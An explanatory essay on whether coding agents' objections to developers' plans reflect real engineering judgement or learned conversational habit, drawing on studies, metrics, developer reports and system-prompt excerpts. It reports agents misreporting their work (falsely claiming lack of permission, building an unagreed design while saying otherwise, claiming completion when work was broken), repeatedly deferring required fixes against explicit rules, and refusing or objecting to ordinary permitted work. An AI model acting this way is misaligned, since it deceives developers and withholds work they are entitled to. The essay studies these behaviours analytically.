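# Whether coding agents that push back on instructions show useful judgement or learned conversational patterns

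## What it means for a coding agent to push back

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back to a developer. Developers say these agents now decline some instructions, correct the assumptions behind others and propose their own designs. Some take this as a sign of useful engineering judgement, while others suspect that the model has learned a conversational pattern and talks like a critical colleague whether or not the plan is bad. A developer deciding whether to reconsider a plan after an agent objects needs to know which explanation is closer to the truth.

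*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. A program adds the developer's message to a longer text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a directory. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a final reply and control returns to the developer. That reply may report finished work or ask a question, but often the main output is the code the agent has changed on the developer's machine. So an agent can object to a plan in its reply and still carry it out in the files, and a record of the conversation alone would not show that it had.

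The harness is the program around the model. Besides the developer's message, the Codex harness sends the model standing instructions written for that model, descriptions of the tools, a note on permissions, any instructions the user has stored for the agent, and the conversation so far. The developer's message is therefore only a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together, and an agent's objections should be judged the same way. If the standing instructions call for criticism of weak plans, a model may criticise a plan that it would have carried out without objection in another product.

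The model is trained in two phases, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a document continues, using books, code, web forums and other text. In post-training, its developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. A tendency to object could come from either phase. Web forums contain many posts in which people explain why a plan won't work, and post-training can strengthen or weaken the model's habit of replying like them.

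### Five acts that share a name

A coding agent pushes back when it declines an instruction, disputes its premise or proposes a different design. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, instead use "pushback" to mean a user correcting the agent or rejecting its work. Calling a user's challenge a complaint keeps the two meanings separate.

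People use "push back" for at least five different acts, even when it only refers to an agent pushing back on a user. Suppose a developer at an online shop finds the checkout page slow and asks an agent to cache the product prices, which means storing a copy of them instead of fetching them each time.

The agent might refuse on policy grounds if asked for something like a script to collect other people's card numbers, but it is unlikely to refuse this request for that reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals into four groups: those that give no reason, and those that cite a lack of capability, the provider's rules, or the wrongness of the act. They judge whether the model complied by what the reply delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the work, or agree and then fail to do it. A policy refusal can be right without showing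 that the agent can tell a good cache from a bad one.

The agent might instead ask for missing information, such as how many minutes out of date a price may be. This is a normal way to end a turn. Whether the question is a good one depends on whether the answer was really missing. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing clarifying questions in code generation, aims to keep the necessary questions and filter out those that the requirements already answer. Asking is different from objecting, but standard safety evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. An evaluation of coding agents that did the same would wrongly count a request for detail as criticism of the plan.

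An agent can also push back by disputing a premise. For example, it runs a profiler and replies that the prices arrive in two milliseconds and that the page is waiting for the shipping calculator. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) defines a premise broadly, as any background information the user supplies in the prompt. A premise is faulty when a defect in it keeps the model from producing valid code that matches what the user intended. Disputes of this kind are comparatively easy to settle because the developer can run the profiler too.

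An agent that proposes another design agrees with the user about the problem and the goal but disagrees about how to reach it. For example, an agent told to keep a copy of the prices on each server may reply that two customers will see different prices for an hour after every promotion, so the servers should share one cache. It is harder to tell whether the agent is right in this kind of case, because both designs can be acceptable. An agent can always think of another design, and that does not mean the original plan is flawed.

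Finally, the agent may decline the work as pointless. For example, a developer might ask for a price cache when the repository already has one a layer down, and a second would add code without saving time. If the agent leaves the code unchanged despite the request, that is abstention.

A single count of all these kinds of pushback is almost impossible to interpret. An agent could score high by being strict about malware and asking a lot of questions, without ever noticing a bad design. The dispute over judgement is about replies that question the merits of the work, by disputing a premise, proposing a different design, or declining the work as pointless.

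### Learned habits and judgement

On the first explanation, the agent objects because something is wrong with the request. It has read the code, perhaps run the tests, and its reply depends on what it found. Training on text doesn't rule this out. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that starts with 347 × 28 and then works out the answer. To predict the rest of the document reliably, a model has to learn how multi-digit multiplication works. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts expert discussion of software well has probably learned a good deal about what makes software fail.

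Under the second explanation, the agent objects because that is what a thoughtful assistant would typically write. Post-training reinforces replies that raters find helpful and careful, and objections sound careful. They are also easy to produce, since a warning about race conditions (faults that appear when two processes touch the same data at once) or future maintenance fits almost any plan. If the product's instructions also ask for candour, the agent may regularly raise objections that have little to do with the plan it was given. Some of these will be right by chance, because some plans are bad.

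Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines a character, the Assistant, which the model then plays. This view is consistent with both explanations. A model playing a careful engineer might reproduce only the engineer's manner, or it might also notice the problems a careful engineer would notice. If it does notice them, its objections would fall mostly on plans that deserve them.

Pushback can be learned and still show judgement. Everything a trained model does is learned, and so is most of what an experienced engineer does. Suppose one human reviewer has learned to object to any database query built from raw user input, because such queries let attackers in. The objection is now automatic, but the reviewer still makes no comment on a safely built query. Another reviewer has learned that reviewers are supposed to comment on every change. Both act out of habit, but only the first reviewer's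 comments carry information about the code. It seems possible for models to learn habits like the first reviewer's. Arena, which tested models on nonsensical questions, concluded that challenging a broken premise appears to be a trainable capability.

The two explanations differ in what the objection depends on. An objection is substantive if the agent raises it when the request is flawed and drops it when someone fixes only the flaw. A stylistic objection depends on wording, tone or habit, so the agent still objects after the flaw is fixed, or stops objecting when the developer states the same bad plan more confidently. Researchers can test for the difference with matched pairs of requests that differ only in the flaw. An agent's objections may be substantive about security and stylistic about architecture, so one verdict need not cover both.

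A problem counts as a flaw here only if the agent could have found it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) apply a similar standard to models that change their answers. They judge a change by the support available at the time, since good evidence can favour a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can turn out true. If a plan will fail because of a contract the developer never mentioned and the repository does not contain, an agent that carries out the plan has shown no lack of judgement.

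### Measuring discrimination

A single objection rarely reveals what it depended on. A set of them can. Discrimination is the rate at which an agent objects to flawed requests minus the rate at which it objects to sound ones:

discrimination = P(object | flawed) − P(object | sound)

Youden's index, which statisticians use to assess medical tests, can also measure how well an agent's objections separate flawed requests from sound ones. It is the rate at which the agent objects to flawed requests minus the rate at which it objects to sound ones. An agent that objects to every flawed request and no sound one scores 1, and an agent that objects to both at the same rate scores 0. A negative score would mean that the agent objects more often to sound requests than to flawed ones.

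Take 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed and 80 sound, and two agents that review them all.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 20 flawed plans | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| Objections to the 80 sound plans | 24 (30%) | 32 (40%) |
| Total objections | 40 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of objections that are right | 40% | 20% |

Both agents object 40 times, and if they write equally well, a developer could work with either for a week and describe them in the same words. But B's objections don't help identify flawed plans. Of the plans B objects to, 20% are flawed, the same rate as for plans drawn at random. Of the 60 it lets through, 12 are flawed, which is also 20%. When A objects, the chance of a flaw doubles to 40%. A's silence is even more informative, since only 4 of the 60 plans it lets through are flawed, or about 7%.

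A's objections are still wrong more often than right because so many of the plans are sound, which is compatible with decent judgement. If half the plans were flawed and A objected at the same rates, it would object to 40 of 50 flawed plans and 15 of 50 sound ones. Its discrimination would still be 0.5, but 73% of its objections would be right. The share of correct objections depends heavily on the quality of the developer's plans, which is a reason not to use it to compare agents across different teams.

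An agent can also object more often without getting better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate these two changes with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They measure how well a model tells requests apart by *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). Applied to coding plans, *H* is the rate of objections to flawed plans, *F* is the rate for sound ones, and *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. *d′* is about 1.37 for agent A and 0 for agent B, which objects to flawed and sound plans at the same rate. A second quantity, the criterion, measures general willingness to object. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, which used safety requests, system prompts mainly changed the criterion.

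The difference in rates is easier to understand than *d′* but does not perfectly separate the two changes. Suppose A kept its *d′* but became more reluctant, objecting to only 5% of sound plans. It would then catch about 39% of the flawed ones, and the difference would drop from 0.5 to 0.34. Reports of the difference should therefore include both rates. The test also needs both kinds of plan, because an agent that objected to everything would look perfect on flawed plans alone. Anthropic's general advice is to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

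### Giving way to the user

The opposite worry about assistants is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or yielding to the user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) apply the label only when the user expresses a belief or preference, the model's reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less grounded in evidence or less likely to correct the user. Their definition excludes warmth, agreement with a user who is right, and changes of position in response to new evidence.

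*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. By this definition, an agent is sycophantic if it reports a race condition to a developer who asks neutrally but agrees that the code is safe when a developer sounds sure of it. An agent that never noticed the race condition is ignorant rather than sycophantic. The paper's scheme also includes incorrect disagreement, such as Agent B's 32 objections to sound plans, so an agent that stops flattering does not necessarily show judgement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can look less sycophantic because it has become more stubborn.

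Deciding whether to push back is hardest after the work is done. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has written a patch that passes its tests, and a user who replies, "No, that's wrong. Redo it." Bui notes that the user may have found a real bug, changed a requirement or misread a correct result. The agent can fail by redoing a correct patch or by defending one that needs to change.

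| The work before the complaint | Works afterwards | Does not work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct; the complaint is mistaken | Correctly kept | **False reversal** |
| Faulty; the complaint is valid | Successful correction | **Missed correction** |

Bui scores the state of the work and ignores the tone of the reply. If an agent apologises and tidies a function but leaves it working, it has not committed a false reversal. An agent that thanks the user for a valid bug report but leaves the bug in place has missed the correction. Either error is easy to avoid alone, for example by ignoring every complaint so that a mistaken one never leads to broken code. Bui therefore averages the share of correct work kept and the share of faults fixed. An agent that ignores every complaint scores 0.5, as does one that fixes every real fault but breaks correct work whenever a complaint is mistaken.

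### Why consciousness can stay open

Applying these definitions requires requests whose merits someone has established, the agent's replies and the state of the files. It doesn't require knowing what the agent experiences or whether it "really understands" the code. Shapira and colleagues likewise cannot directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says, so their experiments look for behaviour that one explanation predicts and the other does not. Knowing whether an agent is conscious would not show whether it objects to the bad plans, because a conscious reviewer can also object out of habit.

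A practical worry behind talk of real understanding is that an agent might separate flawed plans from sound ones by a shallow cue and then fail on the next project. For example, the flawed plans in a test might all contain the word "quick". Experimenters can look for this serious defect by varying the cue while keeping the flaw the same. If the agent still objects to the flaw when the wording changes and the code is unfamiliar, a developer has reason to stop and read its objections, whether or not the agent has an inner life.

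## What developers report

The best evidence that an agent's objections can be useful comes from developers who checked an objection and found it right. One fairly specific account is from a developer who moves data and runs calculations at a quantitative hedge fund. This developer had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in much the same way through several versions of the underlying model. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the agent disputed the developer's plan twice in one day and proposed a better one both times. That had happened perhaps once a week with Opus 4.5 and never with earlier models.

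The fund's code is hard for a language model to work with because it uses Julia, a niche programming language, and the fund's own framework. The developer used to give very specific instructions, and older models followed them exactly, even when the instructions were wrong. Opus 4.6 searched the codebase to find out how the framework worked internally and based its corrections on what it found. When the developer was trying to fix a bug, it correctly replied that the cause was something else. It also correctly warned that hash collisions were too likely in some cases. A hash is a short code computed from a longer piece of data, and a program that uses hashes to identify items will confuse two items that have the same one.

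Anyone can check a warning about hash collisions with arithmetic. If a program assigns *N* possible codes at random to *n* items, the chance of at least one collision is about 1 − e^(−*n*²/2*N*). The developer gave no sizes, but suppose there are 100,000 records. With 32-bit codes, of which there are about 4.3 billion, the chance is 69%. With 64-bit codes it is less than one in a billion. An agent that warned only in the first case would be making a substantive objection. An agent that warned about every hash function would give the same warning in that case. Telling the two apart requires an example of the second case, which the developer's account doesn't include.

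The account makes a few explanations less likely. The developer's 23 lines of standing instructions were mostly about code style, so they probably did not ask for criticism. The developer also mentioned hedging a lot in their writing, which might make Claude more likely to assume that an instruction is wrong. If so, some of the pushback depended on the developer's tone. But the developer presumably hedged with Opus 4.5 as well, so hedging could explain the increase only if the newer model reacts to it more strongly.

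Companies that build products on the model have praised it in similar terms. Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with 28 testimonials from early-access customers. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, wrote, "I love how it pushes back during technical discussions". Igor Ostrovsky, another customer's chief technology officer, welcomed "a more opinionated perspective, rather than simply agreeing with the user". These are advertisements that Anthropic chose to print, and neither executive describes an objection that a reader could check. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, came closer to a measurement. He reported that in CodeRabbit's tests, the model's recall (the share of real bugs it found) rose by over 10%, while its precision (the share of its findings that were right) stayed stable.

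The same announcement says Opus 4.7 is substantially better at following instructions, and warns that it follows literally the instructions that earlier models interpreted loosely or skipped. A model could get better at both following instructions and pushing back on them, but the two aims conflict whenever an instruction is wrong.

### Objections that got in the way

Other developers describe agents that objected to work because it was dull. One asked an agent to add an input for the user's language and region to a widely used function, and to use a default value everywhere for now. The agent found 67 places that called the function, called this a substantial change, and suggested changing only the function and leaving a note to fix the calls later, which would have left code that didn't compile. The developer says some version of this happens every day. Another developer, who uses Claude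 Code daily, has never seen it, and suspects this is because they start each task in a new session with a written plan.

One developer's agent objected to a change because it could take weeks, then finished it in five minutes. Agents seem to judge the size of a job badly. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, collects dozens of users' reactions to that model. One user reported that it still mistakes an hour of its own work for five weeks of a person's. Another saw it choose the worse of two options because the better one would take longer. Weeks might be a fair estimate for people making the edits by hand, and people wrote most of the text that models learn from. These objections therefore look more like a learned pattern than an assessment of the job.

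Some developers conclude that an agent should obey. One accepts criticism when asking for advice but wants obedience after giving a command. Another, in thezvi's collection, had paid $200 and expected the model to do as it was told. A third developer disagrees, having once received a proposed change that copied half of the company's production interface. The person who submitted it had persuaded Claude that some ill-formed requirements had to be met no matter what. thezvi wants a model that departs from instructions only for reasons the user would endorse. This is reasonable, but it requires an agent that can tell good reasons from bad ones.

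The most detailed unfavourable account, published by O'Reilly, comes from the developer of the Quality Playbook, an open-source tool for finding bugs. One agent planned the work and a second carried out its instructions. The developer had told the planning agent that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, version 1.5.6. The agent kept proposing to postpone some of them, although there was no deadline. In one message it quoted the rule accurately but still listed items as acceptable to defer to version 1.5.7, a release nobody had planned.

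Each time the developer objected to the agent deferring work, the agent conceded, then did it again. When the developer asked what it meant by "carry-forward", it replied that it had been inventing a future release to put work into, and called this sleight of hand. Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. It conceded again, and the next morning it proposed shipping with seven known bugs and cited the no-deferral rule to justify this. The developer had the agent search about six weeks of chat history, and it found more than a dozen such incidents, five of them in conversations where the rule was visible. The count is rough because the agent did the search itself.

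If the agent had a real reason to postpone the fixes, it could have given that reason when challenged. Instead it gave way at once and later made the same proposal again, which suggests that its objection was stylistic. The second agent, working from a fresh context, also listed deferral among its options, though it noted that the rule excluded it. This makes a single overlong conversation a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out, because the planning agent sent the second agent its instructions and may have passed the framing on. The developer eventually added a rule that a reply should end when the work is done, without queuing more. The habit then disappeared from the ends of replies, though the developer could not tell whether the rule was responsible or whether they had learned to steer around the problem.

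*Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three agents working in parallel on one release. All three wrote substantial code but left out deliverables the developer had asked for. In their reports the gaps read like defensible engineering decisions, but if the developer had accepted them, they would have shipped a broken release.

An agent can also decline a request for a false reason. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes an agent that blamed a bug on a particular code change and reported a test confirming it. When Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment, the agent falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a different setup. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Luu tried both versions by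 hand and found that the diagnosis was wrong.

### One model, opposite criticisms

Users of Opus 4.7 disagreed about whether it argued too much or too little. In thezvi's collection of user comments, one called it pedantic and argumentative. Another pasted in a revised text, but the model insisted that nothing had changed and refused to continue until the user started a new chat. A third thought it less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 but wondered whether it argued back by reflex. thezvi worried instead that the model had been too agreeable. In *Opus 4.7*, a newsletter post published soon after the launch, maxfavilli considered sycophancy the new model's worst regression. maxfavilli had valued earlier versions for challenging bad ideas, because a wrong assumption about a system's design can waste weeks of work.

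Users' own tests gave conflicting results on how sycophantic Opus 4.7 is. One user compared 11 models and declared it the least sycophantic of all time. Lech Mazur, who runs a different sycophancy benchmark, ranked it in the middle, about level with Opus 4.6.

Both sides could be right about their own sessions, because their setups and tasks differed. The writer Kaj Sotala found that his old custom instruction against sycophancy now made Opus 4.7 too disagreeable, so that it jumped in with objections and missed the point. Other users had no such instruction. Some early reactions came from sessions in which a fault in the product was inserting warnings about malware. One user found the model usually great on a complex task in a fresh session, but much more likely than Opus 4.6 to ignore explicit instructions in long sessions of tedious work. How much Opus 4.7 pushes back therefore depends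 on the setup and the kind of work, which most of the reactions don't describe.

One of thezvi's readers described a case that a count of objections would miss. The reader and Opus 4.7 had discussed two designs, and the model agreed to build the one the reader preferred. It built the other and reported that it had built the agreed one. The reader reverted the work and took the model off the project, but decided on reflection that the design the model built had been better. The model had apparently picked the better design, which showed some judgement, but it never argued for that design and its replies were agreeable and false.

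Even heavy users struggled to say what had changed about Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". *Agent Scope Evasion*, an anonymous wiki page on knowledge-space.pages.dev, breaks down the 173 incidents that the director's log recorded in 17 days. In 73 of them the agent disowned a problem with words such as "existing issue", in 40 it asked whether to continue, and in 18 it stopped early. The script that kept the log searched for phrases, so it couldn't tell whether "existing issue" was a correct report of a bug that predated the agent's changes.

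The head of Claude Code, who posts as bcherny, replied that Anthropic had made two changes in February that would have affected how long the model thought. One let Opus 4.6 set the amount of thinking for each task. He added that a display setting had hidden the model's thinking from the transcripts users were analysing, which had probably skewed their analysis. InfoQ (2026) reported other complaints, including that Anthropic changed the product's standing instructions without telling users and that Claude Code passes some tasks to a cheaper model, Haiku. A developer who notices the agent objecting more or less often may be unable to tell which of these things changed.

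### Reports from autumn 2026

Accounts from the autumn repeat both criticisms. *Claude es contrarian, según este testimonio viral* (Blanco, 2026) summarises an essay by RDX, a developer who uses AI coding tools every day. RDX says Claude systematically contradicts explicit instructions, ignores rules in the project's instruction file, and adds comments to code after being asked not to. RDX also finds the construction "this, not that" in nearly everything Claude writes. This construction gives text the form of a correction whether or not anyone has made a mistake, so a reader could easily take it for disagreement.

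Roland Leth, an app developer, found that a coding agent argued readily but overlooked the assumption that mattered. *The model won't question your premise* (Leth, 2026) describes tests of a food journal app that tries to identify which food is making someone ill. Leth and Claude Code spent six rounds tuning the app against invented diaries with a known culprit. In every round, the culprit made the imaginary person ill about half the time, so often that a real user would hardly need an app to notice. The model, not Leth, had picked that rate. Nobody had written it down, and it went unquestioned in later sessions. When Leth lowered it to a realistic level, the earlier results no longer held.

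Leth reports that Claude Code tests code, reviews its own work and will dispute an approach, so this was not a general reluctance to criticise. It criticised what the conversation drew attention to. Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, gives a related example from another app, where the agent proposed keeping the user's categories in the app's settings. When Leth asked what would happen with two devices, the agent answered that settings don't sync between devices, so the categories wouldn't either, and the plan changed. The agent evidently knew this already but had not used it to question its own plan. Leth adds that the model's considered choices and its arbitrary ones sound alike, so a developer can't sort its objections by how confident they seem.

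A survey from November, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), asked developers more broadly about working with agents. Most reported benefits, and 83% reported a lighter workload. The most common criticisms, each made by 41% of developers, were that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and that they over-engineered solutions. 39% often got output that was plausible but incorrect. Unwanted arguments from agents may bother developers less than the anecdotes suggest, though over-engineering is a way of disagreeing with a request without saying so.

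### Developers correcting agents

Individual stories can't show how common any of this is. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files, and the other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*. The developers had made all of these records public. Tang and colleagues looked for misalignment, which they defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects or challenges the agent, so they didn't count problems that drew no objection.

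A language model, GPT-5.4, extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. The episodes took seven main forms, some more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | The agent turns a minimal database change into a full migration |
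| Misreading what the developer meant | 27.0% | Asked for pagination, the agent builds infinite scrolling |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | The agent reports ten of ten tasks complete, and the feature fails at once |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | The agent adds a test that expects the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | The agent blames an old configuration for errors in the current code |
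| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Asked why a slide is landscape, the agent changes its shape |
| Botched commands | 2.9% | The agent uses a command format that the system does not accept |

None of the seven categories is specifically for wrong objections, but they include some. In the misdiagnosis example, the developer pasted in errors that named particular files, and the agent mistakenly disputed the premise, replying that those files did not exist in the project. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors. Other agents refused to call an available model because their knowledge was out of date, or declined to take a screenshot although they had a tool for it. Tang and colleagues put these refusals in a group where the agent's defaults overrode a stated preference, which accounts for 4.91% of the broken constraints. That group also includes overbuilt scripts, so the figure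 doesn't count only wrongful refusals.

The study's logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, or 1,504. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after explicit correction by the user in 91.49%, corrected itself in 2.99%, and left the developer to take over in 5.52%. The outcome of the remaining 90.67% of episodes is unknown, partly because people report failures more readily than they confirm successes. The study also counts an episode only when the developer complains, which pushes the 91.49% figure up, because an agent that notices its own mistake first will usually give the developer nothing to complain about. The figure is therefore good evidence that developers do a lot of correcting, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents catch their own errors.

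The same definition also excludes good objections from the study, because a developer who agrees with an agent's objection to a plan doesn't complain about it. The dataset would include a wrong objection that annoyed someone, but not the hedge-fund developer's two better plans.

### Nearest counts of objections

No published figure shows how often agents object to the merits of a request in real sessions. The closest figures count how often agents ask questions. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users challenged the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down why Claude Code stopped itself, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or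 incomplete request. Some of those choices may have included an objection to the user's plan, but an agent can also offer two approaches when the user has proposed neither.

Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while *SWE-chat* found the reverse. The samples differ, since *SWE-chat* covers developers who chose to publish their sessions. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons, and notes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

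Code review comes closer to providing a count of disputed objections, because a review agent's comments are mostly criticisms and developers often say why they reject them. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified developers' reasons for rejecting CodeRabbit's comments. In 7,345 rejections (42%), the comment was valid but did not fit the developer's practice. The developer had made the trade-off on purpose in 23.7% of all rejections and preferred another style in 18.3%. One developer was building a prototype and had deliberately left out complexity. In another case, the agent repeated a point that already had a ticket.

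*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) also found that the most common reason for not adopting a comment was a deliberate design decision. Core developers, who know a project best, wrote 81 of the 112 replies that gave this reason. The share of discussions with this reason ranged from 15.5% for Codex to 32% for Cursor. Codex had the highest share of suggestions that developers called incorrect, at 20.6%.

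These figures show that agents often criticise choices that someone made for a reason. They aren't error rates, because a developer can defend a bad decision as deliberate. They also come from code review, where the developer has asked for criticism and an agent that finds nothing to criticise has little to write. An agent in the middle of a coding task isn't expected to criticise, so its rate of unfounded objections could be quite different.

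### Which stories reach the public

Developers post when something surprising happens, and surprising things happen by chance. If an agent disputes plans at random, at a constant average rate of one every five working days, it will dispute two or more on the same day about once in 57 working days. Among 10,000 developers using such an agent, around 175 would see this on any given working day, and any of them might reasonably report that the agent had begun to push back. The hedge-fund developer had more evidence than one unusual day, having compared long stretches of use across versions. But readers of the post can't judge how strong that evidence is, because the developer didn't say how many plans they proposed or how many the agent accepted without dispute.

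Alarming stories spread especially widely. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a user who wrote in late November that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage. Two days later, another user posted a comparison of training results from Claude and a different model, which reached 1.2 million views. Two models can get different results for many reasons, including ordinary differences in skill. A comparison in which Claude did slightly better would have been no less informative, but few people would have seen it.

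Developers' reports establish that some objections are right. The hash-collision warning and the corrected diagnosis are two examples, and they make it hard to maintain that pushback is only ever a learned conversational pattern. The Quality Playbook deferrals are similarly good evidence that an agent can persist in an objection it cannot justify. But a typical report describes a single disputed plan, which is not enough to calculate how well an agent discriminates between good and bad plans. It also cannot separate the model's influence from that of its instructions, its settings or the way the developer writes.

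Cases where an agent wrongly disputes a sound plan are the hardest to find. If the developer holds firm, they may later complain that the model is argumentative. A developer who gives in never builds the plan, so they don't find out that it would have worked, and they may later say the agent prevented a mistake.

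## Objections the agent was instructed to make

OpenAI and Anthropic both use system prompts, or standing instructions, that allow their coding agents to disagree. Most users never read these prompts, so they can't easily tell how much an agent's objection is due to the company's instructions.

### Codex and the technical bar

OpenAI posts Codex's code on GitHub, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the files include what looks like the entire system prompt for GPT-5.5. In Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous user compares two successive Codex prompts, which both contain the same passage, headed "Escalation". The passage allows Codex to "challenge the user to raise their technical bar", but Codex must not patronise them or dismiss their concerns. When it proposes another approach, it has to explain its reasoning. After noting its concerns,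 it should be willing to work with the user.

OpenAI asks Codex to do roughly this: criticise a plan it disagrees with, then build it if the user insists. Codex's compliance is therefore little evidence of whether its objection was sound, though a developer watching might suspect that the criticism was for show.

Other parts of the prompt discourage criticism. OpenAI tells Codex not to comment on requests, "positively or negatively, unless there is reason for escalation", but the passage on escalation doesn't define what counts as a reason. Codex should assume the user wants the code changed unless they want a plan, ask a question or are brainstorming. In the older version, OpenAI calls it bad to propose a solution instead of implementing it. The newer wording is "do not stop at a proposal; implement the fix". If the user asks for a review, however, Codex should lead with bugs and risks,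 and say clearly if it finds no issues. The same model could therefore look compliant or critical depending on whether the user gave an order or asked for a review.

The invitation to challenge probably dates from early 2026. In the GPT-5.1 prompt, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, the personality section only specifies a "concise, direct, and friendly" tone and efficient communication. Hurd (2026), in *feat(personality) introduce model_personality config*, added a personality setting to Codex on 20 January. The newer prompt in the comparison opens much like a copy of the GPT-5.5 instructions on Docs.rs, so it probably belongs to that generation. But the Docs.rs copy, which comes from a modified version of Codex, describes a playful, curious character, while the compared prompts describe a "deeply pragmatic" engineer. Some Codex users' agents may therefore not have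 received the sentence about the technical bar.

OpenAI's *Config basics* lists three values for the personality setting, "friendly", "pragmatic" and "none", and describes the setting as a communication style. OpenAI says that choosing "none" disables the personality instructions. Those instructions include the escalation passage in both compared prompts, so a user who changes the setting to get a different tone may also change whether the agent has permission to challenge them. OpenAI still listed the pragmatic setting in a sample configuration in September 2026. It is unclear whether the current GPT-6.2 models receive the same sentence.

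### Claude Code and professional objectivity

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, as *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* notes, but users can capture parts of it while the program runs. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025) reproduces the 9 December 2025 version, which ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a passage headed "Professional objectivity", Anthropic asks Claude to put technical accuracy ahead of validating the user's beliefs, to hold all ideas to the same standards, and to disagree "when necessary". When uncertain, Claude should investigate before confirming what the user thinks. It should also avoid excessive praise and phrases such as "You're absolutely right".

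These instructions could affect objections in different ways. Without the stock praise, an agent will sound more critical even if it finds no more faults. The instruction to investigate could change what it finds, for example by leading it to profile the slow checkout page before agreeing to cache the prices. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic forbids Claude to propose changes to code it hasn't read, which should also make its objections better informed.

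The passage complicates the hedge-fund developer's account of Opus 4.6, because Claude Code's instructions probably called for disagreement even if the developer's own did not. Claude Code's instructions may also have changed between the two models the developer compared. When Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, it cut the system prompt from 188 lines to 169 and softened several absolute commands. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that Anthropic had trained some of the deleted rules into the new model. If so, an agent can keep following an instruction after it is removed from the prompt, and the lack of a request for criticism in the prompt doesn't show that the agent was never instructed to criticize.

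An instruction can also fail to remove a habit. In the December prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to suggest timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks" or "we can do this later". In April 2026, users still complained that Opus 4.7 inflated its time estimates, though Anthropic may have dropped the rule by then.

It is also unclear whether the objectivity passage is still in use. Anthropic has described an April 2026 change to the system prompt that was meant to make Claude Code less wordy. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) also changed the harness's message to Claude for when safeguards stop a subagent (a separate instance of the model that the main agent starts for part of a job). Claude should now retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user, instead of doing the work itself.

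### Instructions to carry on

In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco found a passage in Claude Code that would suppress many objections. It told the model that the user was not watching and "cannot answer questions mid-task". The model should "proceed without asking" on reversible actions that followed from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco was in fact at the keyboard, and had grown frustrated with an agent that kept starting work that nobody had approved.

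Claude Code appears to insert the passage only under certain settings. On Milco's work account, the agent denied having the passage, but a search of the program file found it. The denial may have been accurate, since the program can contain the text without sending it to the model. Two developers using the same version of Claude Code could therefore have agents with opposite instructions about when to stop.

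Milco added a rule to the instruction file used across all projects, telling the agent that the user is present and that it must let them make any technical decision with more than one defensible answer. Milco doesn't report whether this worked. If it did, the agent would also interrupt when its plan was sound, because most sound plans have a defensible alternative.

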